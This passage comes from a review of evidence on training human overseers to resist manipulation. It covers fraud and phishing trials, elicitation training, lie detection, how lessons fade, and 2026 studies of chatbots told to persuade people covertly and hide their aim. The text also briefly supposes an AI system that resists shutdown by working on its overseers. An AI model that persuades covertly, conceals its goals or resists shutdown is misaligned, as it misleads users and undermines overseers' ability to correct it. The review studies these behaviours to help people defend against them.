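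The lesson most helped people with more financial knowledge and higher cognitive ability. Six months later, among people with less of either, those who had only read the text were less worried about losing money to the frauds than those who had no lesson. Overseers will mostly resemble the first group, but a course that assumes too much knowledge could harm a newcomer.

Some recent studies measure losses to real fraudsters, who have a strong incentive to be persuasive. *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run with the US Postal Inspection Service, of 2,253 victims of mail fraud. The researchers mailed some of the victims a set of warnings designed around the weaknesses that lead victims to respond. Over the next four months, the share of this group who responded to another mail scam was five percentage points lower than among victims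 who received nothing.

*A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024), an earlier conference abstract apparently about the same trial, gives more detail. Inspectors held back letters that victims had sent to scammers, and the researchers matched the return addresses. A single letter cut repeat victimisation by 8.6%, and the letter plus five more mailings, two weeks apart, cut it by 22.4%. If the five points refer to the fuller treatment, about 22% of the untreated victims responded to a scam again.

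The first letter told each recipient that they had paid a scammer. This unusually personal warning resembles the lesson in which students learned from their own ratings that an advertisement had fooled them. The later mailings arrived while the researchers were still collecting data, so the trial shows the effect of continued contact but not how long that effect would last after the mailings stopped.

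A general warning to people who have not just been caught seems to do less. Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024), in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, studied a mass message that a large Danish bank sent to its clients over 40. Using several statistical models, they compared fraud among clients the campaign did and didn't cover, and found no effect.

Practice may help more. GASA's *What Uganda's IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention*, an article from an anti-scam industry alliance, describes a trial with 27,162 mobile phone users in Uganda, in which automated calls let people rehearse their responses to fraud. Six to nine months later, the trained users did about 20% better than the control group, although the article describes this inconsistently, as both 20% fewer people losing money and 20% less money lost. Trained users also complained to the regulator more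 often. If the result holds up, it is one of the few signs that a short exercise can change how people respond to real fraud many months later.

### What counterintelligence courses teach

Fraudsters usually want money within days or weeks, while intelligence officers can spend years on one person and often want only a conversation at first. Elicitation means drawing sensitive information out of someone through seemingly ordinary talk, and the target may never realise it has happened.

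American courses teach staff to recognise common elicitation techniques and the habits that each one exploits. An elicitor may pretend to know about a project so that the target fills in or corrects the details. Another may say "Just between you and me" and share something that sounds confidential, hoping the target will do the same. Flattery exploits people's wish to seem competent, and a request for help exploits their wish to be polite. Trainers also list warning signs, including urgency, offers that are too good to be true, and questions that move towards sensitive topics.

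Honest people do all of this too. A scientist at a conference flatters colleagues, swaps gossip and asks what they are working on. Courses therefore teach staff to report odd approaches and let security officers judge them, so employees don't have to decide alone whether a new acquaintance is a spy.

Recruitment is the longer process of turning someone into a source. Western services traditionally describe it as a cycle in which an officer spots a person with access, assesses their needs and weaknesses, develops a relationship and finally makes the proposal. Small requests come first, and each makes the next harder to refuse. The traditional list of motives is money, ideology, coercion and ego. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), Randy Burkett, a CIA historian, argued that officers should rely instead on the principles of influence described by Robert Cialdini, such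 as returning favours, staying consistent with earlier commitments and agreeing with people one likes. These principles overlap heavily with the fraud techniques in Burke and colleagues' video.

An overseer who works with the same AI system every day would build up a similar history with it, whether or not the system intended it. The parallel is limited because a spy wants the target to hand something over and keep quiet about it, whereas an overseer's decision leaves a record that colleagues can check.

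### A year of test messages

The best experiment on elicitation training comes from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. An earlier MITRE study had found that only 35% of employees told the organisation about an unmistakable approach by a foreign adversary on LinkedIn. In *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations*, Caputo and colleagues (2024) tested whether practice would raise that figure.

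MITRE's *Evaluating Skills-Based Training for Employee Risk Recognition and Reporting of Malicious Elicitations* (2025) describes a trial with 72 employees, mainly people with public-facing jobs or active professional networks, who were randomly divided into two equal groups. Both groups took 30 minutes of awareness training, which consisted of slides on security with a section on elicitation. One group then also received skills-based training, which adds practice and feedback. Over about five weeks, employees in this group received five malicious messages and four harmless networking messages among their ordinary mail. After each round they learned which messages they had judged correctly and which warning signs they had missed.

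The researchers then told everyone that the study was over. Starting two weeks later, they sent 11 malicious emails, one malicious text message and five harmless invitations, such as one to join a network for scientists, over the course of a year. They counted how many of each the employees reported to security. The last two rows of the table give d′ and c, calculated from the group averages. A hit here is a malicious message that someone reports, so a lower c means greater readiness to report.

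| | Awareness training only | With practice and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reported malicious messages | 31.0% | 54.7% |
| Reported harmless messages | 8.5% | 18.2% |
| Replied to malicious messages | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| Criterion, c | +0.93 | +0.39 |

Practice raised the reporting of malicious messages by 24 percentage points, with no clear decline over the year. No phishing trial of a lesson has found a comparable effect. But reports of harmless messages also doubled, and most of the gain appears to come from a greater readiness to report. If the employees who practised had been no better than the others at telling malicious messages from harmless ones, and had only lowered their threshold until they reported 18.2% of harmless messages, they would have reported about 49% of the malicious ones, which accounts for roughly 18 of the 24 points.

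Caputo and colleagues calculated a larger improvement in discrimination, with an average d′ of 1.39 after practice and 1.02 without it. However, they used an unusual method, multiplying each rate by that message type's share of all the messages before converting it. With this method, someone who decided what to report by tossing a coin would score about 0.67 instead of 0. Group averages are also a crude basis for d′, and five harmless messages per person are too few to measure anyone's false-alarm rate well. The practised employees were probably a little better at telling phishing from harmless messages, and were certainly much more willing to report.

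An employer may want employees to over-report in this setting because, as Caputo and colleagues note, a needless report is the least harmful mistake an employee can make. But needless reports increase with the number of honest messages. If one approach in a hundred is malicious, employees with practice would send in about 33 false reports for every true one, and those without practice about 27. The equivalent for an overseer would be asking a colleague to look at a conversation, which is easy once a month but unworkable every hour.

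The practised employees may have guessed that the later messages were tests, whatever the researchers had told them, and this could explain part of the result. They had just spent five weeks discovering that odd messages from strangers were tests, while the other group had never received any. The researchers point out that practice also meant more time spent thinking about elicitation, and they suggest giving a future control group the same messages and feedback to read.

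During the five weeks of practice, reports of malicious messages rose and reports of harmless ones fell, but neither trend was statistically significant, so there is little direct evidence that people improved as they practised. Employees who had been at MITRE longer reported fewer malicious messages. Over the year, both groups became more inclined to report harmless messages.

Very few people in either group replied to a malicious message, and the difference between the groups was not significant. The study therefore measures whether people raise the alarm, but provides almost no evidence on whether practice stops them from giving information away. It also didn't test anyone against a live elicitor. The course described conversations in person and by phone, but the tests were single messages that employees could reread and leave unanswered.

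### What audiences thought of the briefings

Governments train far more people than MITRE did, mostly by lecture. The broadest public assessment of such training is an old one, *Foreign Intelligence Threat Awareness Programs* (1998), which covers 31 government agencies. A US counterintelligence board commissioned it in 1996 from PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre on personnel security, which finished the review in 1997. The reviewers surveyed 1,401 people who had just attended briefings, collected information from 71 of the briefers, sat in on 61 briefings and interviewed 60 senior people, mostly security directors, at companies with government contracts.

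The reviewers concluded that the programmes were working well on the whole. Some 74% of audience members rated the briefers and their information excellent or above average, and the reviewers' own observers gave such ratings to 72% of them. The reviewers judged that most agencies were meeting most of the learning objectives on their list, such as knowing the signs of foreign intelligence interest. Audiences almost always felt that they had learned those signs.

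All of this measures whether the briefings were clear, current and well received. The reviewers did not compare briefed employees with others, stage an approach, or count how many people later reported one. People who have just enjoyed a talk probably can't predict well how they would react to a charming stranger at a conference two years later. In the video experiments on misinformation, one lesson made people more confident but not significantly better at judging what to trust, which is a reason not to read much into such ratings.

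The review found that briefers were weaker at explaining how people's own behaviour abroad might attract attention, and at making clear that spies get caught and punished. Many videos and brochures portrayed the threat well but did not explain how to recognise or report an approach. Most briefers did the job part-time, and very few had their work routinely evaluated. A company that trains overseers could easily repeat these mistakes by giving a gripping presentation about deceptive AI without explaining whom to call.

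### Trained officers who were recruited

Court cases show what can happen when a real recruiter approaches someone with far more training than any briefing provides. Kevin Mallory had been a covert case officer for the CIA and an intelligence officer for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), and recruiting people had been part of his job. In early 2017, when he was short of money, a supposed headhunter contacted him on LinkedIn and introduced him to a man in Shanghai who claimed to work for a think tank.

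According to the US Justice Department's account of the trial, Mallory quickly concluded that the man worked for Chinese intelligence. Mallory kept meeting him, accepted a phone for secret communication and used it to send classified material. In one message he wrote that the other man's goal was information and his own was to be paid. His lawyers argued that he had been leading the Chinese on to expose them. The jury convicted him in 2018, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2019.

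On this account, Mallory's training enabled him to recognize what was happening, but he went ahead because he wanted the money. An overseer's weak point could also be a motive, such as wanting to protect a product launch that a shutdown would ruin, and lessons on tactics would not remove it. Employers deal with motives in other ways, such as keeping people with a stake in the launch out of the shutdown decision.

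Ron Hansen, another former DIA officer, pleaded guilty to attempted espionage for China and received a ten-year sentence in 2019. He had tried to obtain secrets through a serving DIA case officer, who reported him and then helped the FBI catch him. Both had broadly similar training and received an improper proposal, but only Hansen accepted.

Cases like these show that training can fail, but they can't show whether it lowers the risk, because people who turn down or report a recruiter rarely appear in court. If training cut the number of successful recruitments among 1,000 approached officers from 50 to five, the public would still see only the five trained officers who were recruited.

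### Teaching people to detect lies

A more direct approach would be to teach overseers to notice when someone is lying. People are bad at this without help. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) pooled experiments in which people judged whether speakers were lying, and found an average accuracy of 54%, where guessing would give 50%. People accepted 61% of true statements but caught only 47% of lies. This corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2, with a tendency to believe what they hear.

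*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with a control group. Training improved overall accuracy by about d = 0.33, though trained people were still wrong much of the time. If scores on such a test have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, that gain is about four more correct judgements in every hundred.

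The gain came from catching lies (d = 0.42), while accuracy on true statements hardly changed (d = 0.06). The training apparently made people somewhat more discerning, because they would have rejected more true statements if they had only become more suspicious. Only about a third of the studies reported the two kinds of accuracy separately, so this result is less certain than the overall figure.

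Lessons on what people say, such as how much detail a story contains, worked better than lessons on gestures, facial expressions or tone of voice. Overseers who read text on a screen can still use these verbal cues. Training that relied on feedback about right and wrong answers had only a small effect. This seems to conflict with the MITRE result, but MITRE's feedback also explained the warning signs in each message, and its employees had to report messages rather than judge a speaker's honesty.

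More recent work suggests that people detect lies better with a single cue than with many. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, ran nine studies with written statements, transcripts, videos and live interviews. Participants who judged honesty however they liked did no better than chance. Those who judged only by how detailed an account was could consistently tell lies from truths. The students who learned to spot false experts in advertisements also had one rule to apply.

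This rule depends on how people lie. Someone inventing a story usually struggles to supply convincing detail and risks being caught by the detail they do supply. A language model can produce as much detail as anyone asks for, whether or not it is true.

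## How fast training fades, and what boosters do

An overseer may not face a manipulative system until months after training, but most experiments test people only minutes or days after a lesson. The experiment with fake technical-support calls found tentative evidence that a warning can stop working within two weeks. Studies that follow people for longer suggest that a short lesson loses much of its effect within days, although practice and reminders can preserve some of it.

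### Telling forgetting from dropout and practice

Follow-up studies can easily make a lesson look more durable than it is, because the participants who return are often more careful or more interested than those who drop out. If 100 people take a lesson and only the 60 most careful come back, their average score may match the whole group's original score even though all 60 have forgotten something. Researchers therefore follow an untrained group in the same way and compare the people who return from each group. This works only if the lesson doesn't affect who drops out.

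Repeated testing causes a different distortion, because each test makes people recall the lesson and practise using it. Researchers can avoid this by randomly dividing the trained people into groups and testing each group once, after a different delay, but this takes far more participants.

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, found signs that repeated testing affects how long training lasts. In one experiment, people played either Bad News or Tetris and rated headlines before the game, straight afterwards and three more times over about three months. Averages in the paper's supplement show that Bad News players lowered their ratings of misleading headlines by 0.53 points more than Tetris players did, both straight after the game and three months later.

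In another experiment, which left out the regular tests, participants rated headlines before and after the game and then only once more, two months later. By then the difference between the groups had shrunk from 0.42 points to 0.15, about a third of its original size, and was no longer statistically significant.

The two experiments used different participants, so regular testing may not be the only reason their results differed. Dropout was 22% in the experiment with regular tests and 43% in the other. In the experiment with more dropout, heavy news consumers made up 57% of the people who started and 68% of those who finished.

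In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) examined more directly how testing affects retention. People who rated social media posts straight after watching an inoculation video were still better than a control group two days later at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.42). People who watched the video without taking that first test were no better than the control group (d = 0.01). An inoculation game produced a similar pattern. The rating tasks, which researchers had used only to measure learning, also seem to help it last.

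The benefit of testing does not come only from remembering the right answers. In a third experiment in the 2021 paper, players rated a different set of headlines a week after the game. Their average rating of misleading headlines was 3.48 before the game, 2.83 after it, and 2.79 a week later.

The supplement also contains a hint that unwanted suspicion of real headlines may wear off. In the experiment with regular tests, Bad News initially lowered ratings of real headlines by 0.43 points more than Tetris did, but by only 0.15 points more after three months. In the experiment without regular tests, the difference had vanished after two months. Each test included only three real headlines, and Maertens and colleagues consider the measure unreliable. If the pattern is real, regular practice could preserve people's distrust of misleading messages while their distrust of honest ones fades.

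### A month after a text, a game or a video

In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) measured how long the effects of three kinds of lesson lasted, using five experiments with 11,759 Americans. In the text and game experiments, each trained participant took only one test after the lesson, so repeated testing could not sustain the effect.

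The text lesson prepared people for a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are causing climate change. Participants later read the petition and estimated what percentage of climate scientists think humans are responsible. The correct answer is 97%. Without the lesson, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. When people read the lesson just before the petition, their average estimate rose from 85% to 92%. The lesson also told people about the scientific consensus, so part of its effect came from teaching them that fact.

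The table gives the effects as d, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Lesson | What the test measured | At once | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.90) | 0.38 (0.21 to 0.56) | 0.28 (0.09 to 0.47) |
| Game | Distrust of misleading posts | 0.78 (0.54 to 1.02) | 0.24 (−0.01 to 0.50) | Not significant |
| Video | Telling manipulative posts from neutral ones | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.36) | – | 0.23 (0.09 to 0.37) |

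The half-life of an effect is the time it takes to fall by half. If an effect fades exponentially, it loses the same fraction of its size every day, and two measurements are enough to work out the half-life:

half-life = days between measurements × ln 2 / ln(earlier effect / later effect)

For the text lesson, the effect's half-life was 8 × 0.693 / ln(0.739 / 0.384), or about 8.5 days, over the first eight days, and 21 × 0.693 / ln(0.384 / 0.281), or about 47 days, over the next 21. No exponential curve passes through all three estimates, because an exponential curve has only one half-life. If the half-life had stayed at 8.5 days, the effect on day 29 would be only d = 0.07, a quarter of the 0.281 the researchers found.

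Forgetting often works this way, fast at first and slower later. People might forget the details of the petition within days but remember for weeks that nearly all climate scientists agree. Dropout could also contribute to this pattern, since 24% of participants missed the 8-day test and 48% missed the 29-day test, and those who stayed may have remembered the lesson best.

However, the estimates are too imprecise to show that the fading slowed down. Moving the 8-day effect across its confidence interval, with the other estimates fixed, gives a first half-life of 4 to 20 days. Doing the same with the 29-day effect gives a second half-life of at least 10 days, with no upper limit, because the effect may not have faded at all in those three weeks. A single exponential curve that starts at d = 0.69 and halves every 16 days stays within all three intervals. Even on that curve, almost half of the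 effect is gone after two weeks.

The game's effect seemed to fade faster, with a half-life of about five days, but this figure is even less certain. Dropout left an average of 135 people per group instead of the planned 220. The result at nine days is compatible with both no effect and an effect as large as d = 0.50.

The text experiment tested people on the same petition that the lesson had refuted, while the game experiment tested six techniques on a range of topics, so the results don't show that overseers should read texts rather than play games. Maertens and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which both formats taught techniques, and the effect of the text faded faster than that of the game.

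The video's effect seems to last longest, since a 30-second version kept nearly four-fifths of its modest effect for 29 days. But everyone in that experiment had taken the rating test straight after the video. In the earlier video experiments, which tested separate groups at each delay, the effect was no longer significant within two weeks. We would expect this difference if the immediate test helps people remember.

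None of the formats showed the growth in resistance that McGuire expected in the days after a lesson. But his prediction was about arguments the lesson had not covered, and the text experiment used a familiar petition, so that experiment does not refute it.

### Memory, motivation and boosters

In McGuire's theory, people resist mainly because feeling threatened motivates them to prepare a defence. Maertens's doctoral thesis, *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2022), added memory to this explanation. In its memory-motivation model, a warning makes people want to resist, which helps them remember the lesson, and that memory protects them later. Under this model, resistance fades mainly because people forget the lesson.

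As a test of the model, participants in the 2025 experiments took a 12-question quiz about the lesson and rated how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. In all three formats, people who remembered more also resisted more. Motivation mattered less, and in the game experiment it had no significant direct effect. These correlations are weak evidence that memory causes resistance, because attentive people may do well on both the quiz and the main test.

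The booster experiments provide stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned to get a second lesson or not. Eight or nine days after the first lesson, some participants received one of the boosters in the table. The effects in the table were measured at 29 days.

| Lesson and booster | Effect at 29 days (d) |
|---|---|
| Text, no booster | 0.28 |
| Text, same text again | 0.48 |
| Video, no booster | 0.23 |
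| Video, then a warning with no explanation | 0.26 |
| Video, same video again | 0.25 |
| Video, then an explanation with no warning | 0.44 |

The booster that explained emotional manipulation again, without a warning, nearly doubled the video's remaining effect. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A booster with emotional music and a warning about manipulative content, but no explanation, added almost nothing. This is an argument against refreshing overseers' training with just another alarming talk about deceptive AI.

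The results don't fit the model perfectly. Remembering a lesson may be necessary for using it later, but it evidently isn't enough. Showing the same video again improved people's memory at least as much as the new explanation did, but it didn't make them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. A five-minute booster version of Bad News also improved memory (d = 0.54 compared with playing once), yet players' distrust of misleading posts after 29 days was not significantly greater than the control group's.

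The advantage of reading the text twice is also uncertain. It was not significant when the researchers compared the two trained groups directly (p = 0.085). People who read the text twice had also last read it three weeks before the test, while the others had read it four weeks before. The half-life for the later period suggests that a single reading would have an effect of about d = 0.32 after three weeks, so recency explains a small part of the difference.

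The journal's published *Peer Review File* contains several objections to the 2025 paper. In one, John Banas, who co-wrote the meta-analysis on inoculation, doubted that the warning-only booster could ever have worked, because it gave people nothing to think about. The warning also did not make people more motivated (d = 0.02), so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning that did motivate people would help.

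A reviewer said it was unfair to call a 30-day effect "long-term" and wanted Maertens and colleagues to stop comparing inoculation lessons to vaccines. They replied that memory researchers call anything beyond a few seconds long-term, but they added a statement that the lessons protect less than vaccines and wear off sooner. Their terminology is correct, but an employer who reads "long-term" in the title will probably expect the effect to last for years.

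Another reviewer noted that the video experiments, including the one that produced the 0.44 in the table, tested whether people could spot manipulative wording, not whether they could judge what was true.

### How long phishing lessons last

Studies of phishing have found effects that last for weeks or months. *School of Phish* (Kumaraguru et al., 2009) tested a lesson that appeared when people clicked the link in a simulated phishing email. The study had 515 participants, and those who received the lesson still retained it 28 days later. A second lesson made people less likely to give information to fake websites.

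*An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) is the most useful study for planning refreshers. A German state surveying office required all its employees to attend a three-to-four-hour tutorial on phishing, passwords and general security. The researchers then asked different groups of employees to judge 20 email screenshots, half phishing and half legitimate.

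The average d′ rose from 1.11 before the tutorial to 2.13 immediately afterwards, and was 1.60 four months later. The criterion did not change significantly, so employees had become more discerning and not just more suspicious. The improvement had a half-life of nearly four months, compared with days or weeks for the text about climate change. At six and eight months, employees were no longer significantly better than those tested before the tutorial.

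The benefit may not have vanished between the fourth and sixth months. Only 37 people took the six-month test, so a remaining improvement of up to about 0.4 in d′ could easily have failed to reach significance. The tests were voluntary, and only 409 of the roughly 2,000 employees took part. The people tested before or straight after the tutorial had attended later sessions than everyone else, so the groups may have differed from the start.

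*Phishing awareness and education*, by Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues, set out to fill the gap left by the lack of a test at five months. Berens has since written that people kept their ability to detect phishing for five months after a course, a game or an e-learning programme. Reinheimer and colleagues are more cautious about the earlier follow-up studies, the longest of which lasted five months, and say the effects were still perceptible but often no longer significant.

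The surveying office also tried four reminders at six months. A text raised d′ to 1.61, a video to 1.80 and an interactive exercise to 1.73. A shorter text, which kept the advice on detecting phishing but left out the general information about the threat, did not significantly improve on the original baseline. Employees were also more inclined to label any given email as phishing after the longer text or the interactive exercise, but not clearly so after the video.

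A year after the tutorial, employees who had received one of the three longer reminders had average d′ scores between 1.77 and 1.96. Reinheimer and colleagues conclude that the video and the interactive exercise work for at least another six months, but only 12 to 17 people from each group could be matched to their earlier results. Average scores in the text and interactive groups were higher than straight after the reminder, without any further training. A likely explanation is that the people who came back were the better performers. Twenty employees who took the six-month test without a reminder did not score significantly above the baseline at 12 months, so in this case a test alone was apparently not enough.

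The effects of the surveying office's tutorial may have lasted longer than those of the online lessons because it took hours instead of seconds or minutes, and because instructors had employees judge examples and explain their answers. But the test was easier than real work in one respect, since employees were told to look for phishing. In the hospital trial, which counted real clicks, the time since the annual course made no detectable difference. A refresher can't restore much if the original course barely changed behaviour.

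### A refresher schedule for overseers

For a standing group of overseers, these results support a first refresher within about two weeks of the course and further ones every three to four months. The early refresher addresses the steep initial loss after the short lessons. Four months is the longest delay at which the German tutorial still had a significant effect. The surveying office chose reminders every six months, which is cheaper, but by then the researchers could no longer detect the benefit. Security training is usually yearly, which leaves an even longer gap.

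These intervals are a judgement based on a few studies, none of which involved overseers. Other evidence also suggests that reminders help. In the experiment on investment fraud, the lesson's benefit lasted six months only for people who received a reminder after three months. MITRE's employees kept reporting malicious messages for a year after practising, but the test messages they received throughout the year may have worked as reminders. Lain and colleagues found that much of the benefit of phishing training seems to come from being reminded.

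A good refresher would probably be a short exercise in which overseers judge new examples of both sound and manipulative arguments, then learn which ones they got wrong. This combines the explanation that worked as a booster with the practice that testing provides. Including sound arguments would also let the organisation notice if its overseers were only becoming more suspicious. Because emergencies are unpredictable, it also makes sense to start every shutdown review with a brief reminder.

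No one appears to have randomly assigned people to different refresher intervals, so we don't know whether quarterly exercises work better than half-yearly ones. Maertens and colleagues gave people at most one booster in their experiments. In their reply to the reviewers, they predicted that more than five boosters would protect people for many months, but they did not test this. Frequent repetition could backfire if overseers click through the exercises, as many hospital employees did with their phishing lessons.

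It is also unknown how well a lesson lasts when people work every day with the system it warned them about.

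## Experiments that warned or trained people before they talked with a persuasive AI

In most of the studies so far, the persuader was a written message or a person. In 2026, several research teams gave people a warning or a short lesson before they talked with a persuasive language model. In two of these studies, a notice before the chat roughly halved the model's effect on political opinions. In another, a similar notice barely changed which books people chose. All of these studies measured the result in the same sitting, so they are better evidence about reminders given just before a conversation than about training that has to last.

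### A warning before a political conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants rated their position on a political question from 0 to 100, exchanged at least three messages with a language model, and then rated their position again. The researchers instructed the model to argue against each person's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale. The 1,992 people in the first experiment discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the 1,216 in the second discussed one of fifteen political topics with Grok 4.5.

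Before the chat, some participants read a short paragraph warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that somebody can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. A control group read no warning. In the second experiment, another group read the same paragraph and also learned which position the model would argue for.

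Averaged across topics, the warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Naming the model's position made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5 points. But the specific warning could plausibly be about 3 points better or worse than the general one, a margin about as large as the general warning's whole effect.

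The warnings clearly helped, but "half" is also only one way to describe the effect, and the exact fraction is unreliable. Opinions in the control groups moved by an average of 8.4 points, and the warnings reduced that by about 2 points, which is closer to a quarter. The 48% differs because it is an average of percentages calculated separately for each topic, while the 2 points is an average of raw changes. The 8.4-point average is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 16.3. Some of that movement probably had nothing to do with the model, because people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again. A warning can't reduce that part, so it may have prevented a larger share of the real persuasion than either figure suggests.

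Reading a warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100 compared with the control group. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protects people against persuasion without putting them off AI altogether. However, people who still trust AI in general could dismiss a good argument because they have just read a warning. The researchers leave the question of whether this happens to future work.

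### Knowing that it is an AI, and knowing what it wants

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. In the week before this requirement took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether that knowledge protects people. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that claimed to represent a campaign for one of 60 policies. They told it to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal.

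Everyone talked with the same chatbot, but each group was treated differently. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with the label "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner during it. A third saw a card with the same label that also quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. This is intent disclosure, which means telling people what a persuader wants them to believe and how it will try to persuade them.

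Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 with intent disclosure. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points from the AI label. The label failed because people already knew they were talking with an AI chatbot (98% to 99% in every group). Of the people who saw no label, 29.5% later wrongly recalled seeing one.

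An AI label might even backfire if people would otherwise think they were talking with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some people believed they were talking with a chatbot and others with another participant. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had described an AI's position as fixed, which would make arguing with it seem pointless. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite another experiment in which persuasion was similar whichever partner people believed they had.

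Overseers always know they are dealing with an AI, so if Tomaino is right, they may be inclined to leave its claims unchallenged. A course could teach them to object anyway, since the purpose of objecting is to test the claim, not to persuade the system.

Intent disclosure led people to report about half a point more counterarguing on a seven-point scale than people who saw only the label. They also found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, though no angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so they had not simply stopped listening. Persuasion knowledge theory would predict these reactions when people recognise a tactic.

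Disclosing the chatbot's aim seems to have worked in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study and to have added nothing in Orchinik and Rand's. The results are compatible because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had no group that read only a general warning, so they can't tell which part of their card produced the effect. Perhaps people mainly need to hear that the model may be trying to persuade them, and the details matter less.

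That would be good news for overseers, because nobody can write an accurate card for a system whose aims are unknown. The researchers could quote the chatbot's instructions because they had set them. If training accidentally led an AI system to resist shutdown, its overseers would have no instruction to quote and could rely only on the general warning.

### Fifteen minutes as a language model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a lesson of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. Players first predict the next word of a text, as a model does when it learns from large amounts of writing. They then imitate example answers to questions, and finally choose between two acceptable answers, trying to pick the one that a scoring system rates higher. Players also write persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model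 can use emotion and personal details to persuade someone.

About half of the 274 American participants took this lesson, and the rest watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means, without a specific cause, in a test OpenAI devised to measure manipulation. The third helped people choose a hotel in New York and gave priority to certain hotels marked "Featured". Participants knew that no real money would change hands.

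| What the chatbot achieved | After the video | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Donation to charity | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Payment for no stated cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Choice of a promoted hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| Any of these | 59.4% | 48.2% |

The lesson lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% after adjustment for people's background and the scenario (p = 0.045). This is equivalent to a fall of 11 percentage points, or about a fifth, in the share of people persuaded. The evidence is weak because the result is significant only with the adjustment for background. Adjusting only for the scenario gives about 35% lower odds, with a p-value of about 0.10. No scenario shows a significant effect on its own.

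It is also unclear why the lesson would work. Players rated their understanding of AI more highly, but those with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Players' ratings of their ability to notice and prevent an AI's influence hardly changed. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) found the same gap in a pilot course with 14 people. The course raised every part of their self-rated AI literacy except the part about persuasion. An organisation that relies on general AI courses to prepare its overseers may be leaving out the training they most need, which is how to resist persuasion.

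Teaching people about tactics instead of about AI produced a similar drop. In an experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics at ten set points. For example, it flattered them, or praised one hotel and described a better one in a single flat sentence. People with no preparation followed 71.7% of the suggestions it steered them towards. Those who had first read a briefing on the tactics followed 60.0%, and those who had also written an example of their own followed 59.3%. Each group had only 30 people, and neither difference was quite significant. As in McGuire's experiments, there was no sign that active practice worked better than reading.

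The briefing did little to help people recognise the tactics. Participants could flag manipulative messages at any time with an on-screen button, but those who had read the briefing flagged only about 10% of them, not significantly more than the 4% flagged by those with no preparation.

### Promoted books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied shopping. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and had each pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. For each person, the researchers randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as promoted, but they did not tell most participants.

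Some people used an ordinary search engine and others used a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models. In some of the chatbot groups, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to take promoted books. One of these groups learned in advance that the chatbot would promote certain products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each one. In another, the researchers also told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

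The last column of the table measures detection as the share of the books people named as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

| | Chose a promoted book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, promoted books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, promoted books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
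| Chatbot with orders to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

With both the warning and the labels, the rate at which people chose promoted books fell by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Detection roughly doubled but was still poor given that the labels were on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw which books were sponsored but didn't connect this to the chatbot's advice.

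When the model hid its aim, it appealed less to each shopper's personal tastes and described the other books more fairly, and its success rate fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. That was still twice the rate expected by chance, and only 15% of these shoppers reported any bias. A lack of visible pressure is therefore weak evidence that a system has no aim of its own.

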